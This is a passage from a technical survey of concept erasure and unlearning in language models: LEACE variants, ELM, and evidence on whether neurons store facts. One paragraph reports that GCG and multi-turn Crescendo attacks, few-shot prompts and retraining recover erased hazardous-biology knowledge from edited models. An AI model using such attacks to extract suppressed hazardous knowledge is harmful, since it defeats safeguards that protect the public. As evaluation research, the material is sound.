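2. Hiding C within both groups makes c₁ and c₀ zero.
3. If an edit did both, the last term would also have to be zero.
4. But r₁ differs from r₀ because C and W are associated, and m₁ differs from m₀ because a linear signal for W remains. The last term is therefore not zero.

The example of nurses and surgeons in the previous section showed that a concept can remain detectable within groups when it is hidden overall. When the concept is associated with the label we want to keep, it must remain detectable within groups. Nonlinear methods do not avoid this conflict. He and colleagues also prove that if X′ is fully independent of C and still contains information about W, it must reveal something about C among texts with the same W.

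Dangerous virology is an extreme case, because every text about it is also about biology. After LEACE, the average representation of dangerous texts is the same as the average for all texts, while biology texts on average still look biological. The dangerous texts therefore look less biological than other biology texts, which makes them stand out.

### Three edits of the same data

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which hides C within groups without trying to hide it overall. It uses the LEACE formula from the previous section, but the matrix P now picks out up to two directions, one that covaries with C among texts with W and one that covaries with C among texts without W. Researchers need both labels to fit the edit but can then apply it to new texts without labels.

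*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) tries to protect W in a different way. Its method, SPLINCE (spelled SPLICE in some versions of the paper), hides C over the whole population and also requires the covariance between X′ and W to equal that between X and W. Among all projections that meet both conditions, it makes the smallest average squared change to X.

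A small example shows how the three edits differ. Let X be two numbers. The first is +1 for texts with W and −1 for texts without it, and the second marks C in the same way. As before, W and C each occur in half the texts, and their labels agree 90% of the time. The table gives only the first number after each edit. The second is zero after LEACE and 0.8 times the first after the other two edits, so it adds no information.

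| Text | Share of texts | No edit | LEACE | SPLINCE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W and C | 45% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1 |
| W only | 5% | 1 | 1.8 | 5 | 1 |
| C only | 5% | −1 | −1.8 | −5 | −1 |
| Neither | 45% | −1 | −0.2 | −0.56 | −1 |

After LEACE, the average is zero both for texts with C and for texts without it, so C is hidden overall. But among texts with W, those with C are at 0.2 and those without it are at 1.8, so a linear probe can separate them perfectly. LEACE has also reduced the distance between the two most common kinds of text, those with both labels and those with neither, from 2 to 0.4. In real data, which are noisy, a linear classifier would often confuse the two.

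SPLINCE gives the same numbers as LEACE multiplied by about 2.8. This restores the covariance with W but leaves C just as easy to read within each group. It also makes no difference to a linear classifier newly trained on X′, because the classifier can rescale the numbers itself. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that after any two projections that remove the same directions, retrained linear classifiers make identical predictions if training does not penalise large weights.

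SPLINCE can still help when the next layer is left unchanged, as it usually is in a language model. Holstege and colleagues tested this on Llama models with sentences about people's jobs. They wanted the model's choice between "he" and "she" to depend on factual cues, such as "waitress", and not on stereotypes about jobs such as plumber. In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in the factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. This fell to 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE, and both methods removed the effect of stereotypes about equally well. In Llama 2 7B, the factual effect rose from 15.7 to 24.3 after SPLINCE, so the method amplified the effect instead of preserving it. They report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers because it keeps the covariance fixed even when this greatly distorts the rest of X.

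Task-conditional LEACE leaves the first number alone and hides C completely within each group. In exchange, C is no longer hidden overall. Anyone who reads W from X′ can guess C correctly 90% of the time, as they could from W alone. In general, after this edit:

Cov(X′, C) = (r₁ − r₀) × Cov(X′, W)

The better edit depends on the purpose. An employer who wants a screening system to give women and men the same average score has to hide gender overall and accept some loss of accuracy. For dangerous virology, hiding the concept within biology seems closer to what most developers would want, because the dangerous texts would then look like other biology texts.

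### Tests on chest X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested the edits on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Hospitals can share the vectors that an image model computes from such scans without sharing the scans. The wanted label was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept to hide was a chest tube, which reveals that a patient has already been treated. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the association was 0.77.

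The scores below are AUROCs, for which 0.5 is chance. The vectors came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

| What the classifier detects | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis (best classifier) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis (linear) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, among all images (best classifier) | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
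| Pneumothorax (linear) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax (neural network) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis, with a score of 0.771. LEACE had nevertheless passed the usual checks. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, and the best classifier scored 0.804 on all images, below the 0.886 that someone could reach from the diagnosis alone. An auditor who saw only these results would probably have wrongly concluded that the vectors revealed nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

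LEACE also reduced a linear classifier's pneumothorax score by 0.176. Task-conditional LEACE reduced it by only 0.042 and left the tube about as detectable within each diagnosis as LEACE did. A neural network's pneumothorax score fell little after either edit, so LEACE had mostly hidden the diagnosis from linear classifiers without removing it.

The theorem explains only part of the remaining leak, because it covers linear signals and most of the 0.771 came from nonlinear ones, which neither edit removes. Some also came from fitting the edit on one set of patients and testing it on another. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the vectors to be released, a linear classifier scored 0.564 among images without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. Task-conditional LEACE lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. The conflict therefore exists but is fairly small in this case, and the evidence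 comes from a single pair of labels, with only 170 images that show a tube but no pneumothorax.

An older method did worse than no edit. It subtracts from each vector the average effect of having a tube, including the part that is due to pneumothorax. Within each diagnosis, this pushed images with a tube away from those without one, and it raised a neural network's score at detecting the tube by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the image model.

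He and colleagues then tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, using four image models. The association between paired attributes ranged from zero to 0.684, for smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, scores for detecting the hidden attribute among faces with the same wanted label averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over chance remained. The remaining information was again mostly nonlinear, since a linear classifier using vectors from CLIP, one of the four models, scored 0.579 on average and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

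The damage to the wanted label followed the pattern in the small example. Most of it appeared in comparisons between faces that had both attributes and faces that had neither. He and colleagues could predict this part of the damage quite accurately from the unedited vectors, so someone could estimate the damage from LEACE before using it.

Averaged over all 85 pairs, task-conditional LEACE reduced this damage from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, depending on the model. The improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Most of it came from the most strongly associated third of the pairs, where task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of the damage. For the most weakly associated pairs, it did slightly more damage than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one.

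All of these are image models. The theorem applies to vectors from any source, including language models, but the experiments do not show how large the effect would be in a language model.

### What the limits leave open

The limits depend on the mix of texts as well as on the concept. For example, gender and profession are associated in a collection of biographies if most of its nurses are women. Balancing the collection so that half of the nurses are women removes the conflict within it, but the association returns when people use the edit on ordinary biographies.

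The limits also concern what an edit can do to a fixed representation. H(X|C) measures how much information an edit can keep from a particular model's X. A retrained model would produce a different X, which might contain more information about the professions or separate them from gender more clearly. The limit of H(W|C) would still apply if the retrained model's representations were independent of C, but unlearning does not require that. A model can lose the information needed to make a virus more contagious and still represent a text as being about dangerous virology. In that case, neither limit restricts how much other information about biology it can hold.

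## How can a language model act as the classifier for its own erasure?

Methods that erase a concept from a model's representations need labelled texts to determine what a formula or trained network should hide. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, instead uses the language model being edited to identify the concept. ELM is a form of unlearning that lowers the probability of words the model associates with expertise in the target subject.

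### A prefix as a class label

A language model's predictions depend on whatever text comes first. If a passage about viruses follows the words "You are an expert in bioweapons", technical terms become more probable. If it follows "You are a novice in bioweapons", they become less probable. Gandikota and colleagues treat such a prefix as a class label and use Bayes' rule to turn the model's predictions into a classifier:

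P(prefix | text) = P(text | prefix) × P(prefix) / P(text)

The left side is the probability that a text belongs to the class the prefix describes. The model can compute P(text | prefix) without extra training, by putting the prefix in front of the text and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each of the text's tokens.

Dividing the formula for one prefix by the formula for the other removes P(text):

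P(novice | text) / P(expert | text) = [P(text | novice) / P(text | expert)] × [P(novice) / P(expert)]

The last factor is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect comparisons between texts. The rest of the product is low for text that sounds like an expert wrote it and high for text that sounds like a novice did.

ELM runs the same passage through the model with different opening words and compares the probabilities, rather than asking the model whether the passage is dangerous. Eldan and Russinovich got a similar contrast for Harry Potter by training a second copy of the model on the books, but ELM does not need a second model. The idea behind ELM comes from classifier-free guidance, a technique for steering image generators.

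The safe prefix can describe an expert instead of a novice, and Gandikota and colleagues give "expert in biology" as an alternative on their project page. The choice probably affects how much harmless biology is erased too. A novice rarely uses words like "ribosome", so comparing a bioweapons expert with a novice would penalise those words. A biology expert uses them about as often as a bioweapons expert does, so a comparison between the two would leave them alone.

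### The target for each token

ELM uses this classifier to define what the edited model should predict. For every possible next token, it computes a weight:

weight = P(token) × [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η

All three probabilities also depend on the text so far. The exponent η sets the strength of the edit, and at η = 0 nothing changes. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the target probabilities. Doing this token by token is not quite the same as reweighting whole texts, but that would require a sum over every text the model could write.

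Suppose a virology passage so far ends with "The researchers then examined the", and the original model gives "capsid", the protein shell of a virus, a probability of 0.20. The probability is 0.02 after the novice prefix and 0.40 after the expert prefix. With η = 1, the weight of "capsid" is 0.20 × 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.01, a twentieth of its original probability. For the neutral word "results", the three probabilities might be 0.10, 0.11 and 0.10, which gives a weight of 0.10 × 0.11 / 0.10 = 0.11, close to its original probability.

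That is how the method should work, but the example uses η = 1, and Gandikota and colleagues chose a much stronger setting, η = 500. Raised to the 500th power, a ratio of 1.01 becomes about 145 and a ratio of 0.99 becomes about 0.007. The ratio of 1.1 for "results" becomes about 5 × 10²⁰. Taken literally, the formula puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest ratio of novice-prefix probability to expert-prefix probability, even if the original model gave that token a low probability.

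### When the prefixes separate poorly

The formula suggests two ways for the method to fail. This is an inference from the mathematics, not an experimental result.

If the two prefixes barely change the model's predictions, every ratio is close to 1 and the target is almost the same as the original model, so training towards it erases little. This could happen because the model has learned too little about the subject to imitate an expert, or because experts and novices use mostly the same words, as they may in ethics.

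If the prefixes change the probabilities of many ordinary words, the target differs from the original model in many places unrelated to the concept, and the erasure damages unrelated behavior too. For example, an expert prefix may make the model write longer sentences and more formal prose. The formula cannot distinguish words that signal dangerous knowledge from words that signal a formal style.

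Raising η to solve the first problem risks causing the second, because it amplifies small differences, including accidental ones caused by the wording of the prefixes. Gandikota and colleagues found that lower values of η weakened both the erasure and the effect on general benchmarks, which fits this explanation.

Erasure should therefore be cleanest when the ratio is extreme for the words that express the concept and very close to 1 for all other words. Bioweapons have a large technical vocabulary that beginners do not use, which should help, but most of that vocabulary also belongs to ordinary virology.

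### Three losses and a small edit

ELM trains the edited model on a weighted sum of three losses. A frozen copy of the original model computes the targets throughout training, so the classifier does not get worse as the edited model loses the concept.

- The erase loss compares the edited model's predictions on the forget set with the reweighted target. It uses cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predictions match the target.
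- The retain loss makes the same comparison on the retain set, but with the original model's unaltered predictions as the target.
- The fluency loss trains the edited model to keep writing readable text when the erased subject comes up. The original model first continues a prompt from the forget set, with the reweighted probabilities deciding each new token. The edited model then trains on those continuations.

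For the fluency loss, Gandikota and colleagues also follow the prompt with a sentence that calls the concept harmful and proposes a more cheerful topic. They train only on the tokens after that sentence. This seems at odds with their stated ideal of a model that behaves as if it had never encountered the concept, because such a model would have no reason to call a question about a viral protein harmful.

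The forget set consisted of 5,000 biology texts and 1,000 cybersecurity texts of at most 700 characters each, from the collections published with WMDP.

ELM changes the weights through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Gandikota and colleagues used rank 4, which gives B four columns and A four rows, so training adjusts only 32,768 numbers for that matrix. They edited layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B because editing earlier layers worked better than editing later ones. The file for the edit in Bau Lab's published *elm-zephyr-7b-beta* is 5.25 megabytes, while the whole model is roughly 14 gigabytes.

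Restricting the edit to low rank limits collateral damage. With the low-rank edit, Zephyr's WMDP biology score fell to 29.7% and its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 56.6%. When Gandikota and colleagues trained the layers without this restriction, the biology score fell further, to 25.4%, but the MMLU score fell to 45.2%. The exact rank made no clear difference.

### Results on hazardous knowledge and Harry Potter

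They applied ELM to six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. All scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
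| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 |

Across the models, cybersecurity scores ended close to chance and biology scores ended four to nine points above it, while MMLU scores fell by two to five points. The two largest models started with the highest biology scores and ended about as low as the two Llama-3-8B models. They lost only about 2.5 points on MMLU, so size does not seem to be an obstacle to erasure.

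It is harder to say whether ELM is better than RMU. On Zephyr, the model for which Li and colleagues had tuned RMU, the two are nearly tied, with RMU at 30.5% on WMDP biology and 57.5% on MMLU. On Llama-3-8B, RMU did much worse, with 49.4% on biology and 40.1% on MMLU, but Gandikota and colleagues chose the RMU settings for that model themselves. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) searched different settings and got RMU down to 25.0% on biology, with MMLU again at about 40%. So RMU's apparent failure to erase on Llama-3-8B was due to tuning, but its damage to the model looks real.

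ELM was less effective at erasing knowledge of Harry Potter. Llama-2-7B Chat's score on multiple-choice questions about the books fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, still well above chance. This was nevertheless the largest drop among the methods Gandikota and colleagues tried. RMU left the score at 51.0%, and Eldan and Russinovich's WHP left it at 58.6%, even though WHP had stopped the model from producing the expected words in ordinary text. After ELM, the model's MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 45.3%.

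One possible reason is that the novice prefix provides a weak contrast. Someone who has never read the books has probably still heard that Harry is a wizard who goes to Hogwarts, and a model imitating such a person would keep those facts. Web pages, reviews and fan fiction also repeat the story, so the 3,000 extracts in the forget set cover only some of the forms in which it appeared in the model's training data.

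### What each loss contributes

Gandikota and colleagues retrained Zephyr with parts of the method removed. To measure fluency, they had the edited models continue WMDP questions for up to 500 tokens, then used a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to compute the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict. The unedited Zephyr's text had a perplexity of 6.0.

| Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
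|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random target in the erase loss | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |

The classifier needs a retain loss to confine the damage to the concept. It defines a target for the forget texts, but training changes weights that the model also uses for every other text, and only the retain loss preserves the model's predictions there. On Llama-3-8B, MMLU fell to 23.6% without the retain loss, which is no better than guessing. Half the normal retain weight was enough to keep MMLU at 61%. Raising it to full weight added one point to MMLU but let the WMDP biology score rise from 31% to 37%.

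The last row shows a test of whether the self-classification matters. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the reweighted target with random numbers, the biology score stayed at 57.9%, so the novice and expert prefixes clearly contributed to the erasure of biology knowledge. But the cybersecurity score fell to 28.7%, almost as low as with the real target. For cybersecurity, most of the measured erasure seems to come from disrupting the model's predictions on the forget texts, regardless of how they are disrupted.

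The fluency loss helps keep a small model fluent. Without it, perplexity almost triples, possibly because a target with η = 500 often makes odd words more likely. On Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B, leaving the loss out changed perplexity by half a point at most.

Perplexity is a crude measure of good writing, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. Even the full method can produce strange text. When asked about a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus, one edited model wrote about computer viruses and a video game. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) applied ELM to two other models and gave them harmless prompts. The edited Llama-3.1-8B continued the opening "Viral replication requires host cells" with "blah blah blah. I'm not going to talk about that". The edited Gemma-2-2B answered a prompt about carcinogens with a long string of web-page formatting codes.

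Claude Sonnet 4 graded the fluency of these texts from 0 to 2. In the biology experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 1.24 to 0.25 after ELM and to 0.56 after RMU. In cybersecurity, the score was higher after ELM (0.99) than after RMU (0.68). ELM's advantage in fluency therefore depends on the subject and perhaps on the settings, although Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 combinations of settings for each method.

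### Traces inside the model

Gandikota and colleagues looked for residual knowledge by training linear probes on each layer of the edited Zephyr to pick out correct answers to the WMDP questions. The probes scored near chance at every layer for both biology and cybersecurity, as they did after RMU. Nonlinear probes might have found more, as they often do after LEACE.

RMU and ELM affect the sizes of the model's internal vectors differently. On text about the erased subject, both methods give the vectors abnormal sizes in the early layers. After RMU the sizes stay abnormal through the last layer, while after ELM they return to normal in the middle layers. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that RMU's persistent disruption makes its output less fluent. A return to normal size does not show that the knowledge is gone, since a vector of normal size can still carry information about the erased subject.

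They also attacked the edited model with GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a question, makes a model begin a chosen answer. GCG found strings that worked on the original models within 200 steps, but found none that worked on ELM after more than 5,000. Diamant and colleagues, however, used a stronger version of GCG on multiple-choice questions and raised the edited Zephyr's WMDP biology score from 26.6% to 49.3%. Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a question over several turns of conversation and needs no access to the weights, raised it to 54.1%. The first test had asked for free-form answers, and a model that changes the subject in conversation may still give the correct option the highest probability.

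In all their experiments, Gandikota and colleagues used English for the prefixes, the forget set and the test questions, so the results do not show whether an edited model would also fail to answer in French or Chinese.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Gandikota and colleagues say "deeply interconnected concepts" are the biggest challenge for their method, because changing one may affect the others. In their own tests, ELM and RMU slightly reduced accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to the erased ones, and later tests found larger losses.

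Diamant and colleagues wrote questions that are safe but much closer to the erased subjects than anything in MMLU. They had GPT-5.2 sort the WMDP questions into 25 categories per field and write four harmless questions for each, on topics such as how viruses are structured, how they evolved and how doctors detect them. They then tested the edited models that Gandikota and colleagues had released.

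| Test (% correct) | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.9 → 26.6 | 69.1 → 33.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.7 → 52.8 | 60.1 → 53.9 |
| MMLU, high school and college biology | 72.0 → 46.3 | 74.7 → 66.3 |
| Safe questions close to the erased biology | 98 → 28 | 100 → 48 |

On the questions closest to the hazardous ones, the edited Zephyr performs about as badly as on the hazardous ones themselves. The two cybersecurity versions lost about as much, with Zephyr falling from 96% to 35% and Llama-3-8B from 97% to 38%. RMU has the same problem. On the safe biology questions, it left Zephyr at 47%, which is better than ELM, and Llama-3-8B at 26%, which is worse than ELM.

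The new test has only 100 questions in each field, and no human expert checked the biology questions, though one did check the cybersecurity questions. Small models from 2023 and 2024 also answered 98% to 100% of the supposedly expert-level questions correctly, perhaps because the wording of the options gave many answers away. But an edited model that had lost only hazardous knowledge should have been able to use the same clues, so the drop in scores after editing is still evidence of damage.

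The ELM models that Ashuach and colleagues trained separately also lost harmless biology knowledge. Accuracy on high school and college biology fell from 76.8% to 62.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 55.3% to 40.5% on Gemma-2-2B. Their own method, CRISP, suppresses selected internal features instead of retraining the model on new predictions. On the Llama model, CRISP kept accuracy at 74.1% and lowered the WMDP biology score to 30.9%, compared with 41.4% under ELM. At least part of the loss under ELM is therefore avoidable, and the overlap between dangerous and harmless biology cannot fully explain it.

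Much of the damage to Zephyr could be reversed without changing the weights. When Diamant and colleagues put other safe questions and their answers at the start of the prompt, accuracy on the safe biology questions rose from 28% to 93%. Accuracy on the hazardous questions also rose, reaching 47.1% with examples from the safe set and 55.8% with examples from MMLU biology, but only 39.7% with examples from WMDP itself.

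Oddly, the least relevant examples helped most, possibly because ELM trained Zephyr to react to texts that look like the forget set, and a prompt that opens with schoolbook biology looks less like one. In that case, the edited Zephyr lost little of its biology knowledge, safe or hazardous, and its low scores mostly reflect a learned reaction to the subject. With the edited Llama-3-8B, examples never raised the score on the safe questions and raised it on the hazardous ones by at most six points, so its knowledge may be gone or just harder to reach. When Gandikota and colleagues tried to restore the edited Zephyr's knowledge by training it further on the forget set, its WMDP biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%.

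## Is a concept stored in one place or spread across the network?

RMU changes the weights of three layers, and ELM changes the weights of four layers in Zephyr-7B. Whether such a small edit can remove a concept depends on where the model stores it, and researchers disagree about that.

Many developers look first at the neurons. Each layer of a language model has a part that moves information between tokens, and a block of several thousand neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the representation X. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to X. For example, a neuron might be strongly active on text about the Titanic and add a vector that makes "iceberg" more probable. If every concept had a few neurons to itself, developers could erase a concept by deleting its neurons.

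### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property that a model represents, such as "this text is about viruses". Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in X, but vectors of two numbers allow only two directions at right angles to each other. Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions, by using directions that overlap. This can work because most features are absent from any given text, so the overlaps seldom cause confusion.

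Suppose a model represents virology and two other features with two numbers, and spaces the three directions 120 degrees apart. An edit then erases virology by setting the first number to zero.

| Text about | X before the edit | X after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cooking | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) |
| Poetry | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, −0.87) |
| Cooking and poetry | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

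A later layer can read a feature as a linear probe would, using the numbers in the feature's direction as the factors. Before the edit, the cooking text scores 1 for cooking and −0.5 for each of the other two features, so a neuron that ignores negative scores gets the right answer. The edit was meant to remove only virology, but it also lowers the cooking text's cooking score to 0.75, and a poetry text's poetry score falls by the same amount. The text about both cooking and poetry scored 0.5 for each before the edit. Its X is now (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of the three features.

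The overlaps in a real model are probably much smaller. Each representation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. If two features have random directions in a space that size, erasing one removes on average 1/4,096 of the other's squared length. This fits the result in *LEACE* that removing 17 random directions per layer did almost no harm. The damage grows if an edit removes many directions, or if related features have directions closer together than random ones.

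### Several copies of one fact

A model can also store the same fact more than once. Suppose that three layers each add 2 to the score of "basketball" after the words "LeBron James plays the sport of", and that the next-best answer has a score of 3. Deleting any one layer's contribution lowers the score from 6 to 4, so the model still answers correctly. Someone who tests the layers one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

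In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap found something similar in real models. Facts reach the answer by several paths, and making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so they conclude that researchers can interpret facts even though they are distributed. A developer who wants to delete a fact would still usually have to change many neurons.

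### Do neurons have single jobs?

Until recently, the standard view was that individual neurons are hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) said that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition. Researchers therefore began to study features instead of neurons. They found these features by training sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long learned list.

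Neurons can respond to more than one feature without superposition, as *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* explains. Suppose one feature gives two neurons the activations (1, 1), while another gives them (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so erasing one leaves the other unchanged.

Several researchers challenged the standard view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence.

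Cammarata splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and its negative activations, and counts them separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks most neurons that look mixed started with one job and expanded into related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

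These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying on them too much. The figures depend on how many weak activations an auditor includes and on what the auditor treats as one job. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

Other evidence supports Cammarata, though. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to X, not just at what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper to the essay, reports an experiment on another Qwen model, which selects some of its parts separately for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those parts raised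 the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The paper also reports that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, but that some have unrelated roles. It seems fairly likely that neurons have fewer unrelated roles than researchers used to think, but the 90% figure is much less certain.

### Why tidy neurons do not make a concept compact

A neuron with one clear function can still be used for several subjects. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting it to remove knowledge of hacking tools could also damage knowledge of the Bible.

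A broad subject like virology also includes facts about proteins, species, laboratory methods and diseases, and each of these may depend on many neurons. Even if all those neurons were easy to label, someone would have to find them and decide which are also needed for harmless biology.

Larger models use more neurons at a time, even when those neurons are a smaller share of the total. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active on a token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts cover everything the model does on one token, including grammar, so they do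 not show how many neurons store a particular concept.

Even if each neuron represented a single concept, the concepts would still overlap in X. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron adds a vector to a representation of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 of those vectors can be at right angles to one another, so some must overlap. Deleting a neuron removes only that neuron's contribution, but erasing its direction from X also removes part of what other neurons have added.

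### Does knowing the location help?

If developers knew which weights stored a fact, they could change only those. Many methods try to do this, but early tests were discouraging. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that an edit's success does not depend causally on targeting the weights that localisation techniques select, according to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026). Lee, Hwang and colleagues reached the same conclusion for unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025).

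Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that common localisation techniques tend to pick out the wrong part of the network. When a model completes "LeBron James plays the sport of", some layers add "basketball" to the representation of the name, a stage the paper calls fact lookup. Other components then extract that information and turn it into the next word. Common localisation techniques measure how much each component affects the final answer, so they tend to pick out the extraction stage. If an edit breaks only that stage, the fact remains in the representation of the name, and a different question may still retrieve it through other components.

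They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a dataset of 1,567 athletes from three sports. To find the lookup stage, they trained linear probes on every layer and picked the layers where the probes rapidly became better at identifying an athlete's sport. They then trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In one version they changed only the MLPs in those layers, and in another only the components they had selected using a technique called causal tracing. Both versions could change the same number of weights.

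When Guo and colleagues asked about the athletes in a new format, multiple-choice questions, the models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer more often than any of the others, by a margin of more than 40%. The researchers also retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport reveals little about another's, so a correct answer suggests that the knowledge had survived the edit. After edits guided by causal tracing, the models recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup stage. With only three sports, guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the 20% is not clear evidence of leftover knowledge.

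Linear probes gave similar results. After edits based on final answers, probes on early layers still reached almost 100% accuracy in identifying the true sport. Probes identified the true sport least often in the models edited at the lookup stage.

The advantage was much smaller when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete in one category, such as all the basketball players. Most edit locations then worked about equally well. The relearning test was also informative only for the selected athletes. Relearning that half of the basketball players play basketball makes it easy to guess the rest, and on a second dataset of more varied facts, the models relearned almost nothing wherever they had been edited. The best evidence for localisation therefore concerns a few dozen separate facts of one kind, which is much narrower than a subject like virology.

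### Facts planted in known weights

Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, which makes localisation techniques hard to check. Comparing one technique with another shows only whether they agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the location before the model learned the facts.

The researchers further trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on text about 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. The forget set then came from three of the groups, and the retain set came from the other three.

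They tested whether unlearning methods changed the weights that held the forget set. The score is the probability that a method changed a randomly chosen weight from this set of weights more, or in a more telling direction, than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The results below are for email addresses in the smaller model.

SimNPO, which treats the forget texts as negative examples and can adjust the whole network, targeted the right weights best of the three existing methods, but scored just 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex first choose parts of the network to edit, but they targeted the right weights no better than SimNPO and made the model forget less. Boglioni and colleagues also built a very simple method, gradient ascent with a retain set, and restricted it to the right weights. Its score of 0.915 is unsurprising given that restriction.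 More importantly, it made the model forget slightly more than SimNPO did, with less damage to the model's general abilities.

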